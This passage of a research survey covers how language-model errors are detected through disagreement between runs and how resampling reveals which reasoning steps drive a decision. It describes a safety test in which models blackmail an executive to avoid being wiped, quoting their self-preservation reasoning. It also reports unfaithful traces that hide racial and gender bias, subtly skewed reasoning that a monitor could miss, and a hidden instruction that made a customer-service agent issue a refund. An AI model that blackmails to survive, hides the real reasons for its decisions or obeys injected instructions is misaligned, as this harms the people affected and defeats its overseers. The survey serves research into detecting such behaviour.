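Tan and colleagues' most important result, which doesn't depend on any detector, comes from counting errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On the science questions, inconsistent errors fell steeply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. So as models get larger, rerunning them cannot reveal a growing share of their remaining errors. The temperature of 0.5 may have inflated the count of self-consistent errors, since some would probably vary at a higher temperature.

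How common repeated errors are also depends on the model. In Darshan and colleagues' data, they made up 59% to 77% of errors in three of the models but only 16% to 30% in the fourth. These shares count an error as repeated if two out of three answers match, so they are higher than a count of unanimous errors would be. The two diffusion models both failed on 347 of the same questions. On 181 of those, one model repeated its error while the other's errors varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. A question that produces a stable error in one model may therefore produce varied errors, or the right answer, in another.

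### Checking with a second model

Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained a classifier on the verifier's hidden state to recognise wrong answers. The last row of the table shows the results of combining this classifier's score with that of the classifier on the first model.

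The verifier does not have to be large. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the classifier on the model's own state scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. A classifier using only the larger Llama, with no access to Qwen's internals, scored 0.874. An outside evaluator could therefore use an open model to check a closed one, although training the classifier still requires answers already marked right or wrong.

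Other studies suggest that models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where two models that both err at random would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. Real pairs did so substantially more often, and one pair of closely related models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

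These figures conflict less with the 9.6% than they seem to, because the 87% covers only models that got the question wrong, whereas the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Multiple-choice tests also offer few wrong answers, often including one that is especially plausible. A second model helps mainly when it has information the first lacks. A model from a different developer is the better choice, but its agreement does little to rule out a popular misconception. For such errors, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) recommends checking the text against external sources or filtering unreliable training data, because measuring uncertainty will not expose them.

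### Inventions that build on earlier ones

An error can also become stable partway through a response. Suppose a model is writing a biography and has no information about where the subject studied. Several universities are about equally probable, the decoder picks one, and another run would probably name a different one. But the chosen name is now part of the input for everything that follows. Given that university, a particular faculty or professor becomes the natural thing to write next, so the model is much less uncertain about the next claim, even though it is as baseless as the first.

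Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared models with a stronger one as they wrote. At the start of a fabrication, the weaker model's uncertainty about the next token rose, and so did its disagreement with the stronger model. The uncertainty halved within a single token, but the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. During that interval, the model's own probabilities look normal while the text is still going wrong, so a detector that relies only on those probabilities, or on samples drawn from them, has little evidence of the fabrication.

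To see what this does to semantic entropy, Chakrabarti had four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, answer open-ended factual prompts. A version of Claude with web search checked each claim. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on those that began a series. In the largest model it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later fabrications were also nearly four times as numerous, 10,900 against 2,858, so most of the false claims were where semantic entropy is weakest as a detector. Some imbalance is inevitable, since a series has one beginning and can have many later members. The ratio fell with model size, from six to one in the smallest model to about two to one in the largest.

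Chakrabarti found that fabrications clustered even within responses that contained both true and false claims, which suggests that differences in topic difficulty do not fully explain the clustering. In a further experiment, the stronger model ran alongside the weaker one and steered it away from tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, without changing their average disagreement. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This method needs the stronger model at every step, so it is useful for testing the mechanism but is not a practical fix.

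It is doubtful that SelfCheckGPT shares the weakness, though Chakrabarti expects it to. SelfCheckGPT generates its extra passages from the original prompt, so they may not contain the same invented university, and their later claims should differ too. The signal should weaken most when the extra samples continue from text that already includes the invention. The study also switched off the models' reasoning mode. In a long trace, a model can return to an early claim and correct it, and it is still unknown whether this breaks the chain.

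### Does training narrow a model's answers?

Disagreement between runs can expose a confabulation only if the model's confabulated answers vary from run to run. They usually do in a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, to produce answers that people prefer and, for reasoning models, to solve problems with checkable answers. This further training could concentrate the model's probability on a single answer, even if that answer is wrong.

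*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with the version trained to follow instructions, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. All the sampled answers fell into a single group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the trained one. In a larger test of 790 questions, with ten answers each, this happened on 40% of questions. When all the answers to a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, so its AUROC on such questions is exactly 0.5. Token entropy did slightly better on them, with an AUROC of 0.60.

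In another series of models, Liu traced most of the narrowing to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. The share of single-group questions was zero for the base model, 1.5% after training to imitate good answers, and 4% after DPO. But the effect varied greatly between training recipes. The share was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 0.5% for Tülu 3, whose training included both DPO and reinforcement learning.

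The size of the effect is uncertain. Liu grouped answers by the pairs of letters they shared, and grouping them by a numerical measure of similar meaning raised the share from 40% to 79%. In a test of 50 questions, the share fell from 32% to 8% when the limit on answers rose from 40 to 200 tokens, yet a test of 200 questions at the longer limit gave 33.5%. Agreement between runs does harm only when the shared answer is wrong, but TruthfulQA contains many questions designed to produce such answers.

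The evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct. In the version used for reasoning models, a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared a Qwen2.5 model before and after training with GRPO, a common algorithm of this type. Correct solutions became more alike on all six mathematics benchmarks by all three measures of diversity. On grade-school problems, one of these measures fell from 0.59 to 0.38. These results don't show that the model's wrong answers also converged, which is what would cause a detector based on disagreement to miss them.

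There is a good theoretical reason to expect models rewarded only for their success rate to become overconfident. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 99%. Letting the 1% drop to zero barely lowers the reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts this with a reward equal to the logarithm of the right answer's probability. The logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the model has a strong incentive to keep some probability on every plausible answer. Models trained this way still had good success rates. Overconfidence may therefore result from the choice of reward, which developers could change.

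Training logs can't settle the matter, although developers routinely record average token entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that this average combines successful traces with failed ones, and reasoning with formatting, and that it doesn't measure the entropy of whole traces. Liu cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning increased token entropy while reducing answer entropy. A model trained this way would vary the wording of its reasoning more but give the same answer more often.

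### Newer models and longer reasoning

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family that shows how misleading agreement between runs can be on hard questions. In the audit, 53 people on a graduate computing course sampled 50 answers per question to graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1's majority answer had an average vote share of 0.89, against 0.82 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but it was right slightly less often, 48% of the time against 52%. On about three-quarters of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed, and the majority answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time.

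Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed version of each model and again found higher agreement without higher accuracy. An exploratory check on three Claude models found the same overconfidence in the most capable one. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. The larger model's overconfidence fits the idea that training narrows a model's range of answers, but Ding did not identify the cause. Asking for written reasoning reduced the smaller model's error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

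*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three open models trained specifically to reason on 17 tasks, and agreement between runs was a useful signal in every subject. With eight runs, vote share had an average AUROC of 0.79 in mathematics, 0.76 in other technical subjects and 0.71 in the humanities. The models' stated confidence performed slightly better overall, but not on law questions or competition mathematics. When the researchers varied how long one model reasoned, agreement was a markedly weaker signal with long reasoning than with short.

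Using both signals was the improvement that needed the least compute. Averaging vote share and stated confidence over two runs gave AUROCs of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75 in the three areas, better than either signal alone with eight runs. The gain was largest in mathematics, where the two signals overlapped least.

The best single signal seems to depend on the model. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested two language models and found that agreement between runs beat stated confidence on every dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompting a model to reason improved its answers but made the remaining errors harder to detect. Methods that compare runs were less affected than those that read internal states or ask the model to judge itself.

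Models trained by reinforcement learning can still provide useful signals. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three training methods and found that the model trained by reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before it began to reason. After a complete trace, however, that model's confidence was the best of the three at identifying reliable traces. This confidence is measured within each trace, so it could complement agreement between runs.

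All the reasoning models in these tests are small or medium-sized open models, with at most about 30 billion parameters where the size is known, so there is little evidence that disagreement exposes confabulation in the largest current models. Those models still need a check of this kind, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several studies in which reasoning models gave false answers to factual questions more often than other models did.

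### Two meanings of confabulation

Researchers divide errors along similar lines but use different names, and "confabulation" now has two nearly opposite meanings. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use it for a confident error that persists through any change to the question's wording, the instructions or the sampling. If any such change produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. That term comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", which people answer with "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) avoids the word "confabulation" and divides errors into transient and stubborn ones.

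| Source | Error that varies | Error that persists | What changes between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Confabulation | Excluded | Irrelevant details, such as the seed |
| Tan and colleagues | Inconsistent | Self-consistent | Seed |
| Darshan and colleagues | Flickering | Ghost | Seed |
| *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* | Transient | Stubborn | Seed |
| *Rethinking Hallucinations* | Prompt-sensitive | Persistent | Wording of the prompt |
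| Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Wording, instructions and sampling settings |

Yarin Gal co-wrote both the 2024 paper that introduced the first meaning to this field and the 2026 paper that argues for the other. The newer usage follows clinical psychology, where confabulation fills a gap in memory. A model that gives a different wrong birthday in every run is confabulating in both senses, because its answer is arbitrary and no rewording of the question helps. A model that answers correctly in some runs is confabulating only in the older sense, and one that always repeats the same myth is confabulating only in the newer.

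Kim and colleagues found that the distinction matters in practice when they tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of semantic illusions but only 4% of persistent errors, and failed to detect about a third of each. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to admit that it didn't know, persistent confident errors fell from 36% of all errors to 4%, because the model now admitted uncertainty on most of these questions under at least one version of the prompt. The detectors missed half of those that remained.

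Many errors that look like firm false beliefs may therefore be guesses from a model that was not given the option to decline. Giving it that option takes less compute than repeated sampling and removes many errors before any detector is needed. But the errors that remain are more persistent, and disagreement between runs is least informative about them.

### What high and low spread allow one to infer

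Disagreement between runs supports a stronger conclusion than agreement does. If a question has only one right answer and ten runs give one date six times, another three times and a third once, at least four of the runs are wrong. An evaluator can tell this without a reference answer. The inference fails if the question allows several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that legitimate variety in the possible outputs raises the measured uncertainty of correct answers and makes them harder to tell from errors. Before calling a scattered set of answers confabulation, an evaluator should check that they contradict one another. Even if they do, the model may have the knowledge but retrieve it only in some runs.

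When answers vary little between runs, another run would probably give the same answer, and the model did not choose it arbitrarily at that point in the text. The model may know the answer, but it may instead have learned a misconception, relied on something it made up earlier in the text, or become overconfident through training. It may also have missed that the question was ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that models often settle on one interpretation of an unclear question and answer it consistently, with less apparent uncertainty than they show on questions they get wrong.

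Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of its 200 errors, half recur in every run and half change between runs, as do a quarter of its right answers. Among the 700 questions with unanimous answers, 100 are wrong, or 14%. Among the other 300, 100 are wrong, or 33%. Suppose a better model makes half as many varying errors but just as many repeated ones, as the trend with size suggests. Its overall error rate falls from 20% to 15%, but its unanimous answers are still wrong 14% of the time. The error rate among its varying answers falls to 19%, so disagreement is a weaker sign of error than before, while agreement is no more reassuring. To find the repeated errors, an evaluator has to check the answers against a reference text or another model that is likely to answer the questions correctly.

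## What does comparing the reasoning add to comparing the answers?

Two runs can reject the same job candidate for different reasons, so an evaluator who wants to know why a model rejects candidates, and not just how often, has to compare the traces.

A trace may not contain the real reason, though. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) describes the usual test, which adds a hint to the prompt, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." If the model follows the hint and the trace never mentions it, the trace is unfaithful. The résumé traces were unfaithful in the same way. The race and gender suggested by the candidate's name affected the decision, but the traces almost never mentioned either.

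Finding the sentence that changed a decision takes an experiment, since a sentence can regularly accompany a decision without causing it. Résumé runs containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, yet Macar and colleagues found that the sentence had a minuscule effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

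The experiment keeps the first part of a trace and generates the rest again many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it to measure what they call the counterfactual importance of a sentence. To test sentence $S_i$:

1. Keep the text before $S_i$ and generate 100 continuations. Each begins with a new sentence, $T_i$, and ends in an answer.
2. Keep the text up to and including $S_i$ and generate 100 more.
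3. Discard the continuations from step 1 in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, since they don't show what happens without it.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

For step 3, a small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program measures how similar the lists are. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data. Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart:

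$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\|Q]=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $A'$ is the answer without the sentence, $A$ is the answer with it, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". If 50% of the continuations end in "yes" without the sentence and 90% do with it, the sentence's importance is 0.51. If the share rises only from 50% to 54%, the importance is 0.003.

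In one of Bogdan and colleagues' examples, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit usually takes four binary digits, so the model's early reasoning pointed to 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply from there. An older technique, which interrupts the trace and forces an immediate answer, missed this change because the model had chosen a good method but had not yet done the calculation.

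The two techniques also gave different results for which kinds of sentence matter most. Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, while sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered most with resampling. Once the model has a plan, most continuations carry out the same calculation, so resampling the sentence that contains it has little effect.

Du and colleagues point out that divergence has no direction, so a high value doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its final answer or away from it. Divergence can also rise when probability only shifts between irrelevant answers. They use a simpler measure from reinforcement learning, the advantage, which is the probability of reaching a given answer after a step minus the probability before it. In one geometry problem, a small Qwen model stopped twice to look for a mistake, using similar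 words each time. The first check left the probability of its eventual answer unchanged. On the second, the model found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

### When a deleted idea comes back

Deleting a sentence often fails to delete the idea, because the model writes it again a few lines later. The deletion then seems to have no effect, even if the idea is essential. Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's resilience, which is roughly the number of times they must remove it before it stays away:

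1. Resample the trace from the target sentence onwards.
2. Search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the score, move to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no close match appears, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

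$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The original formula requires only the first new sentence to differ from $S_i$, whereas this one requires every later sentence to differ from it.

### Does a model blackmail to save itself?

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a well-known safety test. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, and their traces include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader would naturally conclude that the model blackmails Kyle to survive.

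The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, sooner than any other kind in all four models. Once they no longer reappeared, the outcome hardly changed. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which, with only two possible outcomes, would be like a shift from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a decision to email Kyle about the affair, mattered more. This difference appeared only after the researchers excluded continuations that repeated the deleted idea; the original measure had shown roughly equal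 importance for every kind of sentence. Inserting self-preservation sentences into traces also barely changed the blackmail rate.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences probably rationalize the decision rather than drive it. The labelling makes this more convincing, because GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to label a plan that emphasized survival as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's importance, if anything.

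Even after a sentence about survival is removed, the prompt still gives the model a reason to want to survive. It contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model could act on that reason without writing it down. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive, although they argue that a model dealing with a complex situation usually has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them.

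Planning also seems important partly because of how importance is measured, since a continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat. The finding about self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily have turned out to need sentences about it.

### Why handwritten edits can mislead

Writing a new sentence into the trace and seeing what the model does next is a way to test whether reasoning matters with less compute. Macar and colleagues compared this method with resampling in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or proposed an alternative. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from different models or from the same model's other traces. For resampling, they had the model generate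 many possible next sentences at the same point in the trace and picked those with the intended meaning.

Sentences from outside the trace had, on average, almost no effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. In one trace, the model was considering whether Kyle's lover had the passcode needed for the wipe. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" led it to drop the idea and consider writing to the board. In another trace, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" had no visible effect, and the model went on discussing Kyle's keycard.

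The table shows what happened immediately after each insertion, including in a separate test on maths problems. In the remaining cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the inserted sentence but continued with the same plan.

| Task | Handwritten: no effect | Resampled: no effect | Handwritten: plan changed | Resampled: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
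| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Maths | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled and handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan about equally often, so the difference in final decisions must come largely from what happened later or from the kind of change. The pattern reversed in maths, where the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. So an evaluator can't assume that resampled edits always have the larger effect. Their main advantage is that they test the model on text it might have produced itself.

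Models are also good at repairing damage to their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine open reasoning models, on problems that all nine had solved, and sampled eight continuations of each edited trace. Most models still reached the right answer in most cases, even after the researchers inserted false facts or faulty steps. When a paragraph about slavery and the American Constitution was inserted into one model's work on a maths problem, the model wrote that it had nothing to do with the two-digit number and returned to the problem. An evaluator who saw only the final answers might conclude that the damaged steps didn't matter, and miss that the model had detected the damage and worked around it. Recovering from irrelevant text often lengthened the remaining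 reasoning by more than half.

The models usually recovered by expressing doubt. About 15% of the sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt, and after most edits the share rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences. But when another model paraphrased a trace, keeping the content but making the style more assertive, the share fell to about 8% in the text that followed, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. This is a problem for counterfactual importance, which treats sentences with the same meaning as interchangeable. If style alone can affect the answer, some of a sentence's influence may come from its wording.

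### How an unmentioned hint affects the reasoning

Resampling can also reveal how a hint influences a trace that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these questions, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

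They then truncated each trace after its first sentence, its second and so on, put each truncated trace in a prompt without the hint, and generated 100 continuations of each. Any remaining preference for the hinted answer had to come from the text of the truncated trace.

The longer the fragment, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Some increase is inevitable, because the full trace argues for that answer and ends by giving it. It is more informative that the rise began well before the conclusion and that the model, which no longer had the hint, did not immediately detect anything wrong with the reasoning. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often in hinted traces.

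Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. On their account, the hint slightly alters many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check, so the resulting reasoning is biased but real, not an argument invented after the model has settled on the professor's answer. A monitor that searches a trace for one dishonest sentence could therefore find nothing, even though the trace as a whole is skewed.

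The résumé traces fit this account. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for white men tended to push the decision in the direction of the overall bias, though the correlation was modest (0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the effect of race and gender on the decision. So something can influence a decision mostly through the trace even if the trace never mentions it, and comparing many traces can reveal a bias that no single trace shows.

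Du and colleagues ran a similar test with a different result. They asked a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a person had behaved badly in each of 100 everyday conflicts, with and without a cue suggesting that the person was not in the wrong. The share of traces with at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer was 58% without the cue and only 15% with it. In one example, the model was almost certain to give the cued answer from the first step, and nothing in the trace changed that probability.

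The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, where it could determine the answer directly, and the model agreed with it 95% of the time. Macar and colleagues removed the hint before resampling, which isolated the influence of the reasoning text. Their hints were probably weaker too, since such hints leave a model's answer unchanged more than 80% of the time. Hints may act through the reasoning only when they are too weak to determine the answer directly.

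### Following the answer through a trace

Resampling a trace at regular points shows how the probability of each answer changes as the reasoning proceeds. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* used these changes to predict whether a trace would end in the right answer. The study took one trace for each of 300 grade-school maths problems, sampled five completions after every step and calculated the entropy of the five answers. When the entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next, the trace ended correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% when it rose at least once.

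The steadiness of the decline in entropy predicted correctness, but the size of the total decline did not (correlation −0.06). Wrong traces had a slightly larger total decline on average, since a model can also become certain of a wrong answer.

The pattern held in larger tests, though its size varied. On the full set of 1,319 grade-school problems, 93.2% of the steady traces were right, compared with 81.7% of the others. On 500 harder problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%, but only 27% of traces were steady. Repeating the original test with three random seeds gave an average gap of 9 points, compared with 22 originally. Five completions are also a small sample. If all five agree at one step and one differs at the next, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.50 nats, which is enough to disqualify the trace.

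Comparing the reasoning has little advantage over counting answers for predicting errors. It used about an eighth as many tokens as a 40-run vote, but votes over only three or five complete runs sometimes did slightly better when the study compared the methods on the same number of questions.

Entropy also doesn't show which answer is ahead. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* in which a model first favours 12 and then switches to 18. If the split goes from 80/20 to 20/80, the entropy is the same before and after. They therefore track the whole distribution and measure how many answers remain plausible, how often the leading answer changes, how far the probabilities move and when one answer takes a lasting lead.

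They also sort failures by whether and when the right answer was the most probable one. In some wrong traces it never was. In others it was the most probable at the start and then fell behind, or moved ahead midway and fell behind again. Sometimes it was still the most probable at the end, but the run sampled a less likely answer. Someone who looked only at the final answers would see the same error each time, but the first kind suggests that the model couldn't solve the problem, while the last is closer to bad luck.

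The study covered sixteen open models, and even those with similar accuracy could have very different mixes of these failures. Traces from the same model on the same benchmark also varied more than the averages for different models did. The study took only one trace per question, however, so some of this variation must come from differences between questions rather than between runs. Instruction-tuned models considered fewer answers and committed earlier than base models, which fits the evidence that further training narrows a model's range of answers.

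Du and colleagues' results suggest that many wrong answers originate in the trace. When their models answered maths problems without an extended reasoning mode, they favoured their eventual wrong answer from the start in only 1% to 3% of wrong responses. In the smallest model, the step most likely to change the outcome of a wrong response was the one that stated the final answer, which suggests the model often made up an answer at the last moment. With extended reasoning, the same model more often moved gradually towards its wrong answer, and favoured that answer from the start in 12% of cases.

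Another approach needs less compute because it doesn't resample. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) calculated the model's uncertainty at every token of a single greedy trace and trained a classifier on the shape of the resulting curve, including its average level and slope. On grade-school maths, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and it reached 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. On logic puzzles, it scored 0.80 for one model but only 0.52 and 0.55 for two others, close to guessing. Uncertainty generally fell less in wrong traces than in right ones, but other features of the curve had opposite relationships to correctness in ordinary and reasoning models. A classifier trained on one kind of model may therefore not work on another. Outside evaluators also usually lack the access needed to calculate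 these curves.

### Can a reader find the important steps?

Reading a trace takes far less compute than resampling it, and evaluators increasingly use language models to do it. Du and colleagues tested whether such a judge could identify the steps that changed the outcome. The task is hard partly because only about 2% of the steps in their main test did so. The best off-the-shelf judge did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the highest possible given the noise in the data.

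Training the judges helped, mostly on responses with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were correct picks in responses with a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were in responses with a right one. Some of the success on wrong responses may come from a shortcut, since the decisive step is often the one that gives the answer.

The same problem affects AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The step that issues the refund appears to be the cause, but the agent had decided to issue it one step earlier. On a benchmark of agent failures, the best method for identifying the responsible step from the transcript was right only about 14% of the time. The paper proposes changing a step and rerunning the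 agent instead.

Even the résumé results are hard to predict from the text. Remarks about overqualification often led to a "no", and "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the share of interviews for one résumé by 2.7 percentage points. But "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about one point for four of the eight résumés in Macar and colleagues' detailed results. This may be because resampling compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written. If much of the trace is already about seniority, a hedged "maybe" could be milder than the likely alternatives.

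### Cost and other practical limits

Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, analysing a trace of that length takes 14,400 continuations, or around 30 million tokens if a typical continuation is half as long as the trace. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

Even 100 continuations give imprecise results for a single sentence. If the true share of "yes" is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 7 points. Tests on hundreds of sentences will also produce some large differences by chance. Du and colleagues deal with this by looking for lasting changes across neighbouring steps. In the résumé study, the researchers generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé,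 resampled only once from each sentence and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. Averaging shows the usual effect of a kind of sentence, but not its effect in a particular trace.

The method also needs outcomes that vary. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten maths problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and they ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed. If a model gives the same answer in every run, every sentence has an importance of about zero. Du and colleagues note that counterfactual importance is least reliable in this case, because there may be very few continuations that begin with a sentence different from the original. Resampling therefore can't explain the stable errors that counting answers also fails to detect. To study those errors, an evaluator would have to change the prompt, for example by adding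 or removing a hint.

A step can be necessary and still have low importance. In a long logical calculation, a good model may write each intermediate result in every continuation. The answer depends on those results, but none of them changes the answer's probability, because the model would have produced them anyway.

Using embeddings to measure similarity adds another source of error. Embeddings can place two sentences close together because they share a topic, even if one endorses a threat and the other rejects it. The resilience score then counts the rejection as a return of the original idea. The median threshold is also arbitrary, and the best cut-off could differ between planning and self-preservation sentences. In the blackmail study, GPT-4.1-mini labeled the outcomes and sentences, and its mistakes could obscure real differences or create false ones.

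### Computation that never reaches the text

Resampling shows how changes to the text affect the answer, but it can't directly measure what happens inside the network. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the internal activations of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer far earlier than a monitor reading the trace, while the models kept writing as if they were still working it out. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine.

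*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that models often move from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps left the answer's probability unchanged. Resampling can also detect this, because continuations from later sentences will all agree. It can show that the remaining text has no effect on the answer, but it can't show what fixed the answer.

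*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that a sudden jump in an answer's probability can show when the answer becomes fixed without showing which step was responsible. When the researchers cut traces just before such jumps, the model could often still reach the same answer from the remaining text.

Measures based on a model's internals only partly agree with resampling. Bogdan and colleagues identified parts of the network that focus on a few earlier sentences, and found a correlation of 0.22 between how much attention a sentence received and how much it affected later sentences under resampling. The effects of blocking attention to individual sentences correlated with the resampling results at 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given the noise and the different kinds of influence the methods measure.

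Boppana and colleagues found that models backtracked or seemed to have a sudden insight almost exclusively in responses where the probes also detected a large change in the model's internal belief. These moments therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, even though much of the text around them may not influence the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for evaluators who can see only the text.

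## Does variation between runs show that a skill is fragile?

A model that solves a task in some runs and fails it in others may have fragile competence, meaning that it can do the task but succeeds in a single run with a probability well below 1. You can't see this in an average score. Suppose a steady model always solves five tasks out of ten and never solves the other five, while an erratic model solves each of the ten in half of its runs. Both average 50%, but on a task picked at random, the steady model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of three runs, and the erratic model only 12.5%. The chance of at least one success in three runs is 50% for the steady model and 87.5% for the erratic one.

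### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

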